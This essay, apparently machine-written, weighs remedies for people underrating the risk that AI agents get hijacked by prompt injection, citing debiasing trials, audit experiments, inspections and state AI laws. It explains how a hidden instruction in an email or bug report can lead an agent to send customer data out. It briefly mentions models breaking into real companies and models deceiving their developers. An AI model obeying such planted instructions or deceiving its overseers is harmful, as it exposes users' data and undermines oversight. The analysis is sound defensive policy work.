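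A company might instead have one person rate an agent's risk and another its benefit. But Skagerlund and colleagues found almost the same correlation between risk and benefit ratings whether the same people or separate groups gave them, so splitting the task probably won't help if both raters share an impression of the agent. A risk rater who had never used the agent or heard how much time it saves might do better.

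Another approach is to have people consider the opposite of what they believe. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the opposite* (1984) with two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, some participants had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. Similarly, a developer who has just read that 20 attacks on an agent failed could ask whether the test would have seemed just as realistic if all 20 had succeeded.

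In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer had experts list arguments against a number they had been given. This reduced anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. For someone configuring an agent, the number could be a vendor's published attack rate, and the arguments could be the ways their own tools and data differ from the vendor's test. Liking an agent is harder to argue against than a number, though, because people may not notice that it has influenced them.

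In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. The online summary *The premortem* describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010) in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Once the students had also thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. That rise may have been reasonable if the solutions were good, but a developer who imagines a prompt injection and thinks of a filter to stop it could feel reassured before anyone has built the filter.

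*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports larger tests of the method, in three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and gave reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also had a side effect, as people who imagined failing were more likely to blame it on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as doing more research or revising a prediction.

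The lack of action is the most worrying result for agent security. A team that imagines a breach might blame a brilliant attacker or a flaw in the vendor's model, both plausible causes, and leave the agent's access to the mailbox and the shell unchanged. Asking only for causes that the team could remove might help. In the four studies, individuals predicted mostly personal or sporting outcomes, so a team with authority over a real system may behave differently.

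### Training people to resist bias

Training is meant to have an effect that outlasts a single decision. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play an educational computer game or watch a video about several common biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes). A single session with the game reduced bias on their tests by at least 30 percent immediately and by at least 20 percent two or more months later. The video's effect was smaller at first but lasted about as well.

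Critics of such training object that people may improve only on questions that resemble the lessons, or only when something reminds them that they are being tested for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch Challenger, some before the training and some after, without telling them it was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis.

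This is fairly good evidence that training can carry over to a different kind of problem. However, who trained first depended on the course timetable, not deliberate random assignment, and a mistake in a classroom doesn't have consequences like the loss of a spacecraft. The training also targeted confirmation bias, not the influence of perceived benefit on perceived risk. It might teach a developer who believes an agent is safe to look for attacks that succeeded, but it would do less for someone who never thinks about attacks.

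The Challenger case also bears on whether people can learn to treat lucky escapes as warnings. In experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. This suggests a simpler method, which is to add a question to incident forms, such as what would have happened if the attacker had typed the address correctly. Adding the question would take almost no effort, but the experiments used invented scenarios, so we don't know whether an engineer who fills in the form every week would keep thinking about the answer.

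### Asking programmers for security

The strongest evidence on remedies for programmers comes from studies of how they store passwords. To store passwords securely, a website should hash each one, converting it into a code that is hard to reverse, and add a random salt so that identical passwords get different codes. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, studied 20 computer science students, and a follow-up brought the total to 40. The students had to program the registration process for a university social network. None of the 20 whose instructions left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 whose instructions asked for it achieved some level of security.

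Many of the students who had not stored the passwords securely claimed that they would have done so for a real company. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to do a similar job for a sports photo-sharing site, offering some €100 and others €200. They excluded one freelancer, who had guessed that it was a study, from the statistical tests. Of the 21 freelancers whose instructions asked for secure storage, 13 delivered it in their first submission, compared with 4 of the other 21.

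When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the supposed start-up pointed this out and asked them to store the passwords securely. Twelve of the 18 who got this message then hashed the passwords, which they could evidently have done from the start. The typical freelancer took about three hours to send new code. Several thought the client was responsible for requesting security, and one asked for another €20.

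Asking for security did not guarantee good security. The 13 submissions counted as secure included some that used MD5, an outdated method that is easy to attack. On a seven-point scale, where 6 or more corresponds to industry best practice, only 5 of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security scored 6 at the first attempt, as did 2 of the 21 who were not asked. One freelancer who used MD5 said he had stored passwords this way many times and had "not faced any security issues". Like the developer with 500 uneventful sessions, he was relying on a clean record, even though the client had asked for security.

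Part of the difference between the two groups may also come from which freelancers took the job. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the offer that mentioned security, and 12 of 18 accepted the one that did not. If less confident programmers turned down the more demanding job, the rest would have done better even without the request for security. But the student studies found a similar effect, and the 12 freelancers who added hashing when the client complained must already have been able to do it.

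A manager could apply this to an agent by including a security requirement in the assignment. "Connect the agent to the support mailbox" leaves security to the developer's judgment of the risk. The manager could instead write "Connect the agent to the support mailbox so that nothing in an email can make it send customer data out." A developer who thinks an attack is very unlikely would then still have to restrict where the agent can send messages, or explain why not. However, prompt injection is harder to prevent than bad password storage, and no standard library solves it in a few lines of code.

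Planning the code first helped much less. Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, asked 138 programmers to write code or a rough outline of code for storing a password. They told 61 of them, without mentioning security, to first write down how the program should behave. More than half of these 61 scored zero on the same security scale, and their average was 1.03 out of 7, compared with 0.47 for the other 77. Programmers in both groups often thought they had stored the password correctly. A general instruction to stop and think therefore seems a poor substitute for telling programmers what the client wants.

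In 2026 the programmer who receives the request may be an AI model. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compared prompts across 400 AI-generated web applications, and security scanners reported fewer flaws when the prompt focused on security. But that prompt was also longer and more prescriptive, and it led the models to build more features, so the security wording may not have caused the reduction. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) compared six pairs of applications generated with and without a security prompt. All six pairs differed in the same direction, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if the prompt had no effect. Both studies tested the models' output, so they can't show whether writing such a prompt makes a developer think differently about risk.

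### Reminders, guidance and better data

The largest experiment with AI programmers was about fairness rather than security. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 programmers write algorithms to predict 20,000 people's maths test scores from the kind of information on a job application. Most were students at a machine-learning bootcamp, who did this as graded homework, and the rest were freelance engineers. The researchers could compare every prediction with a real test score, so they measured the quality of the algorithms rather than the programmers' opinions of them.

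One group of programmers got data with realistic gaps in who was included, which tends to produce biased predictions. The second group got data without those gaps. The third got the flawed data with a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a plainly written paper on how to correct for the gaps. Within each group, the programmers' rewards for good performance also varied at random.

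Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit arose because programmers with better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less variable. Suppose the true attack rate is 5 percent, and developers' guesses range from 0 to 4 percent before the reminder, with an average of 2 percent, and are all close to 2 percent after it. The later guesses have less error overall, but on average they are still about 3 percentage points too low.

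The technical paper helped programmers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and wrote worse algorithms than programmers who got only the reminder. This is discouraging for companies that respond to prompt injection by circulating a guide. A short course might do better if someone checks that developers understand it and can apply it.

Programmers who showed less unconscious gender bias on a psychological test did not write less biased algorithms. A remedy could therefore change someone's attitudes without changing the product. For agents, the equivalent of better data might be a ready-made configuration that limits what the agent can reach, or measured attack rates for the available models. The comparison is loose because flawed training data directly affects a prediction, whereas a developer can always override a safe configuration.

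Warnings can also make managers too cautious. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether fictional companies should adopt AI for hiring and for lending. Before the second case, a third read an opinion piece arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, a third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and a third read nothing. The pessimistic article lowered managers' willingness to recommend the AI by 0.28 standard deviations and raised the perceived chance of lawsuits by 0.19. The optimistic one raised willingness by 0.19 and lowered the perceived chance of lawsuits by 0.12.

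Yet in these cases the AI treated groups less unequally than the human process it would replace. Managers who saw figures for the human process rated the AI more favourably and thought lawsuits less likely. The articles may have contained useful arguments, so readers were not necessarily wrong to change their minds. But both perceived risk and support for adoption depended on which article readers were randomly assigned, and a frightening memo about agents could likewise lead a company to reject a well-defended agent. Measurements of both the agent and the alternative would give managers a better basis for deciding.

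### Structured assessments of AI products

Several recent trials took AI practitioners through a structured assessment of a product before anyone built it. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool of the same name that shows people reports of past AI incidents and suggests who might use their application and how it could hurt someone. The participants were 42 people at Google with experience writing prompts for language models. They first listed possible harms from an email summariser on their own. They then practised on another product with either Farsight, a simpler version of it or an ordinary written guide, before listing harms from an article summariser, again on their own.

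People who had practised with Farsight listed 2.4 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The written guide made no real difference. This suggests that people learned something from the tool that they could still use without it, at least within the same 60-to-90-minute session. Raters did not judge the longer lists more serious or more realistic on average, though they barely agreed with one another. People can also list more harms without estimating a higher risk, since a developer can name ten ways for an agent to fail and consider each one negligible.

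*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the inverse relation. In the study, 24 industry practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and designers, rated the benefit and the privacy risk of a proposed AI product before and after assessing it. The product was either a meeting assistant or a feature for choosing who sees a social media post. Afterwards, 10 of the 24 saw either more risks or fewer benefits. They may have understood the product better. But thinking about dangers for 40 minutes may also have made them like it less, and the affect heuristic predicts that its benefits would then seem smaller too. We can't separate these explanations, because the study had no group that skipped the assessment and Lee and colleagues reported the two kinds of change together.

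The trial randomly assigned half the practitioners to fill in a worksheet and half to use a version in which a language model made suggestions. Thirteen privacy experts, who did not know which reports were AI-assisted, rated the relevance of the risks at 5.1 out of 6 in those reports and 4.1 in the worksheets. The practitioners considered their own plans effective for 78 percent of the risks they had identified, but the experts gave the plans an average of 3.9 for how well they addressed the risks, just short of "slightly agree".

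This overconfidence about safeguards could matter more for agents than failing to think of an attack, because a developer who trusts a weak filter will underrate the residual risk. Risk assessments may even encourage it. In *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), 21 students and researchers familiar with AI used a tool that matches new products with past incidents. Afterwards they were more confident in their risk-assessment plans and rated the revised plans higher on every other quality they were asked about. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour or more improving a plan will usually think it has improved. *RiskRAG* (2025) found that 74 percent of participants preferred fuller risk reports for AI models to standard documentation, but this preference does not show that anyone judged the risks better.

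A better test would give people a system with known weaknesses and count how many they find. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) does this for software tools used in threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system before building it. The study compared an AI-assisted tool with Microsoft's on two deliberately insecure applications. Researchers could test developers in the same way, for example with an agent that has one unsafe connector and one harmless connector that looks dangerous. Developers would be underrating the risk if they missed the unsafe connector and overrating it if they removed the harmless one.

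### Which remedies to try first

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is and how closely the trial resembled decisions about agents.

| Remedy | People tested | What the trial measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for security | 43 freelance programmers | Working code | 13 of 21 secure when asked, 4 of 21 when not |
| Better data | About 400 AI programmers | Working algorithms | Less biased predictions |
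| Farsight | 42 AI prototypers | Harms listed unaided | 2.4 to 3.0 more than before |
| Debiasing training | 290 graduate students | Choice in a business case | 29% less likely to make the biased choice |
| Planning the code first | 138 programmers | Code or an outline of it | 1.03 out of 7, compared with 0.47 |
| Considering the opposite | Students and experts | Judgments and estimates | Less bias |
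| Premortem | 2,345 people, mostly making predictions | Confidence and action | Less confidence, no more action |

Asking for security ranks first because the freelancers thought they were building a real product and the students had responded similarly. The fairness experiment was much larger, but its best remedy would need more adapting before use on an agent. Only the debiasing training has results from as late as two months afterwards, so it would rank higher if someone repeated the trial with developers.

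The top remedy also depends on the person who asks. The freelancers' client could spot the problem just by looking in the database, where the passwords were readable. A manager who has never heard of prompt injection won't ask for protection against it, and one who is delighted with the agent may not think protection is worth three hours of a developer's time. Developers may not raise the matter either. One participant in the *Privy* trial thought they would hide such risk assessments from their bosses because they feared getting into trouble for what they had missed.

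## Evidence on institutional checks

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully and factories polluted less when the factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors. This is the best evidence for institutional checks, which are rules, roles or outside bodies that constrain a decision whatever the decision-maker believes. No known trial has tested such a check on people who build AI agents or approve their deployment, so the case for applying checks to them rests mostly on evidence from factories, workplaces and roads.

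A check can work without changing anyone's mind. The developer who turned down a $10,000 filter for the mail and web tool had put the expected yearly loss at $1,000 instead of $50,000. If the company required the filter on every agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the developer would install it while still thinking it a waste of money, and the company would be $15,000 a year better off. The requirement would have the same effect whether the developer was too fond of the agent, had never heard of prompt injection or wanted a launch bonus, so it is useful when nobody knows which of these causes matters most.

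The same rule wastes money on agents that don't need the filter. If an agent's expected loss is only $5,000, the filter saves $2,500 and costs $10,000. Suppose that every agent covered by the rule has an expected loss of either $50,000 or $5,000, and that developers would never install the filter on their own. The rule then pays for itself only if more than a third of the agents have the higher expected loss. Whoever writes the rule still has to judge the risk, and may like agents as much as the developers do, but that person judges it once for the whole company and has time to look at measurements.

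### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with high pollution potential since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

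Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 on average.
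- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants kept particles in chimney smoke within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings.

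Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant under the old system and about 5 percent under the reform. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the same firms reported more truthfully on plants that had not hired them, so the reform had not simply attracted more honest firms.

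Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The plants had reason to take an honest report seriously, because about one in ten had had its water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the study. Accurate audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on the findings.

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which parts mattered. Random assignment might be useless without the rechecks, or the higher fee might have caused much of the effect by making it affordable to take samples. A company that copied only the flat fee could not expect the same result.

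The Gujarat auditors also differed from a developer who sincerely underrates a risk, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is invented. The advisers in the valuation experiment believed their biased figures, and a small reward for accuracy did not correct them. Rechecks and bonuses might therefore do less to correct a reviewer who sincerely thinks an agent is safe. Random assignment could still help, because taking a client's side was enough to bias the advisers, and an auditor who neither works for the client nor hopes for its business next year has less reason to take sides.

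A company could use nearly the same design to test AI agents. A central office would assign an outside firm to attack each agent, and a second firm would repeat a random fifth of the attacks on the same version of the agent. If the first firm reported that 0.1 percent of attacks succeeded and the second found 5 percent, the first had either used weak attacks or misreported the results. This works for measurements that another team can repeat, but not for estimates of the chance that an agent will cause a disaster within five years.

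### Frequent inspections and small penalties

Inspectors can reduce harm even when nobody has falsified anything. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces randomly selected for a safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. If those costs came from the same injuries, the average cost per injury was also about 19 percent lower, so the inspections may have prevented some of the more serious ones.

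The researchers looked for costs to firms, the usual objection to inspections, and found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. A sample of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but the results make serious damage to a typical firm unlikely.

The study did not measure whether managers thought their workplaces were more dangerous afterwards. The managers may have learned about hazards they had overlooked, or just wanted to avoid a fine. An inspector of AI agents could look for similarly concrete hazards, such as an agent that reads strangers' email and can also reach stored passwords. However, one visit might have a shorter effect, because an agent can change with every new model or connector, while an unguarded saw stays dangerous in much the same way for years.

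The chance of being caught matters as well as the size of the fine. Suppose a company checks every team's agents each month. Under one policy, a careless team has a 50 percent chance of being caught and pays $1,000 if it is. Under another, the chance is 1 percent and the fine is $50,000. Either way, a careless team pays an average of $500 a month. But 89 percent of careless teams would get through the first year without a fine under the second policy, compared with about one in 4,000 under the first.

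People who learn from experience tend to discount rare outcomes, so frequent inspections with small fines should deter them more than rare inspections with large fines. Psychologists tested this by repeatedly tempting 816 students and paid online volunteers to break rules. Frequent inspections prevented more violations, although the average cost of a violation was the same under both policies.

Speed cameras provide related real-world evidence. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars over several years. Part of their analysis compared drivers just above and just below the cut-off speed for a ticket, who are otherwise much alike. Getting a ticket reduced a driver's rate of speeding by a third and the rate of repeat offences by 70 percent, while a higher fine had little further effect. This suggests that experiencing a penalty matters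 more than its size. The study doesn't directly test frequent inspection, because it compared drivers who had and hadn't received tickets, not roads with many and few cameras.

Developers of agents could face a small, frequent penalty if an automated test attacked each agent every week and any agent that failed lost its outgoing access until someone fixed it. Each failure would take up an afternoon of the developer's time. Teams might learn to pass the test without making the agent safer, as Gujarat's auditors learned to produce readings just below the limit. The attacks would therefore have to keep changing. Nobody appears to have measured how such a policy affects agent security.

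### Disclosing a conflict and reporting an incident

Letting developers assess their own agents as long as they declare their interest, such as a bonus that depends on the launch, is cheaper, but such disclosure can make matters worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that people did not discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt they had met their moral duty or exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

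A manager who reads the declaration likewise has reason to think that the developer's 2 out of 10 is too low, but can't tell from it whether the right number is 3 or 8. Asking the developer probably won't help, because the advisers in the valuation experiment knew they were biased and still underestimated by how much.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce its harmful effects outside the laboratory. They are sceptical of the more favourable experiments, which often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A developer who likes an agent isn't usually lying, so those experiments are a poor guide to the developer's case. These findings don't count against publishing an agent's measured attack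 rate, which the manager can use in place of the developer's opinion.

Aviation is the standard model for reporting incidents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, and removed their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly. The system covers near misses and other safety problems, not accidents, so people can learn from a danger before it kills anyone.

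Flying has become much safer since then, but engines, warning systems and training have also improved, and no study has randomly assigned some airlines to go without a reporting system. Counting reports doesn't show whether reporting works either, because if the number doubles, there may be twice as many dangerous events, or people may be twice as willing to report them. So the evidence that reporting itself prevents accidents is much weaker than the evidence for audits in Gujarat or inspections in California.

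Pooling incidents involving agents still makes statistical sense. In the earlier example, the company's 100 developers had about 50 compromises in total, but most developers had none. A shared log would show all 100 developers every compromise that anyone had noticed. It would not include the unnoticed ones, and a developer who expected to be blamed for a near miss would have a reason not to report it.

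### Restricting what an agent can do

The most direct check on an AI agent is to remove its access to whatever it doesn't need. An agent with no way to send data out cannot leak the customer list, whatever its developer believed about its safety. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these deterministic controls from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that recognises most but not all attacks, and advises against relying on detection alone.

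A design called CaMeL restricts agents more selectively. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces the security rules. For example, a customer's bug report might contain a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. When a user asks an agent to answer the report, the interpreter treats the report as outside data, so the instruction cannot become a new step in the program. A rule could also block any message that combines private records with an address taken from a stranger's email. The customer could still mislead the agent by lying about the bug.

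These are inferences from the design, and the brief contains no measurements of how much these restrictions reduce losses in companies that use agents. Restrictions can fail, as when Anthropic's supposedly sealed test machines turned out to be connected to the internet. Users can also switch them off, as they often do with Claude Code's permission requests, so a safe default that anyone can change is a much weaker check than a limit that only an administrator can lift.

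Restrictions also make work slower and less convenient. One proposal is to grant each permission only for the task that needs it and revoke it straight afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. If the safe configuration is annoying enough, people will find a way around it, perhaps by using a personal account that the company can't see. The company would then know less about the risk while being reassured by its policy.

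### Testers, reviewers and courts

Outside tests in July 2026 revealed large differences between companies' models that no developer could have discovered by using them. That deployers then restrict the vulnerable agents, and lose less as a result, is still an inference. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that AI companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and that independent evaluators should therefore have more access. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with that argument, but they may not be representative, because accurate risk reports rarely make the news.

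A bug bounty pays outsiders for each security flaw they can demonstrate. Bounty hunters earn money by finding problems, whereas an auditor hired by the developer may lose a client by doing so. The public competition to hijack agents shows that a crowd can find plenty of weaknesses, but it did not measure whether anyone fixed them. Bounty hunters also look for flaws that are easy to prove, so a company might receive many reports about connectors that leak data and none about its decision to give the agent a mailbox.

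A company could give its security team the power to veto a deployment. No known study has measured how well this works for AI agents, but it should help if the reviewers notice problems that the developers miss. Suppose developers overlook half of the dangerous configurations, and reviewers overlook half of those they review. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the dangerous configurations will get through. If the reviewers use the same agent every day, admire it for the same reasons and overlook exactly the same problems, half will still get through. Having the reviewers report to a different manager won't fix this overlap, but giving them measured attack rates or choosing some who don't use the agent might.

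A veto can also do harm by blocking worthwhile deployments. The mail and web tool is worth $70,000 a year after its expected losses, so a three-month review costs $17,500. If the review leads the company to buy the filter, the company will recover that cost in about 14 months. If the review finds nothing to improve, the company won't recover it. Reviewers have little reason to hurry, since people will blame them for a leak but won't thank them for the hours an agent saved. A company could counter this by recording the value of the deployments that reviewers refuse or delay, alongside the incidents they prevent.

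Legal liability works differently because it changes which losses a company has to pay for. In the earlier example, $40,000 of the $50,000 expected loss fell on customers. A company that counted only its own $10,000 would expect the filter to save it $5,000 and would not buy it. If customers could recover their losses from the company, it would expect to save $25,000 and would buy the filter.

This remedy suits developers who know the risk and accept it at other people's expense, but it does little for those who misjudge the risk. A developer who thinks the total expected loss is $1,000 will refuse the filter no matter who has to pay for the loss. An insurer might help by basing the premium on its own estimate, so that the developer's estimate no longer matters. But insurers usually learn from loss records, and few such records exist for AI agents. Both effects are predictions from economic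 reasoning, not measured results.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws that impose some of these checks on the largest AI developers. The laws apply to companies that train frontier models, which are the AI models trained with the most computing power. They mainly address catastrophes, and they do not cover most businesses that connect such a model to an email account.

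| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Required independent audit | No | No | Every year |

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The approach is meant to reduce risk now and to produce evidence for later policy. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety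 and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Companies that expect large benefits from AI can therefore influence the institutional checks as well as the deployments.

California gives companies 24 hours to report an incident when people are in immediate danger, a shorter deadline than for other incidents, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains. Illinois has a similar rule. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximum fines. The New York and Illinois laws cover companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's revenue.

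The 72-hour reporting deadline in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts when the developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it doesn't help until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into real companies. The Act also defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. A hijacked agent that forwarded a customer list would not normally qualify, and neither would most near misses, which are the events that aviation safety staff most want reported.

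The Illinois audit is the closest of these legal checks to the Gujarat experiment, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the most significant difference between the three laws. But the audit is more like the system that Gujarat's reform replaced than like the reform itself.

| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat's reform | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
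| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How pay is set | By negotiation | Flat fee, then a bonus for accuracy | By negotiation, but it can't depend on the result |
| Rechecks | None as routine | A random fifth of readings | None required |

Illinois has some protections. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, the lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish it with appropriate redactions. A public signature could make an auditor careful. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer. Losing one client would hurt the auditor's business, because only a handful of companies are large enough to need this audit.

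The Act already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering it, and legislators could move closer to Gujarat's design by extending that fee to pay auditors whom the state assigns. Random assignment would be harder, since few firms have the expertise to audit a frontier developer and some of them may already work for one. Rechecks would also raise secrecy problems. Developers may insist that auditors read documents on the premises and may restrict their notes, and a second team would double the number of outsiders with access.

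Even an honest auditor might miss a risk that the developer has underrated. The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires it to follow its own framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds in that framework. If its staff are so impressed with the model that they think a danger is remote, they may set a lax threshold, follow it and pass the audit. An auditor would be more likely to find the problem by attacking the deployed system than by comparing the company's documents with its procedures.

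California has started to build a market for AI audits without requiring developers to have one. SB 813, which the California State Senate says takes effect on January 1, sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems whose developers volunteer them. Moses notes that a court may treat such an audit as relevant but not conclusive in deciding a developer's liability. That gives companies some reason to volunteer, though those that expect to do well are the most likely to. Another law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029.

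California may soon go further. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Mandatory testing would not rely on volunteers, but its value would still depend on who picks the testers and what happens when a model fails.

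Congress could also change what the states can do. A draft bill from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a revised version in November, the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum. The Illinois law already lets a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's requirements, but only if that rule includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.
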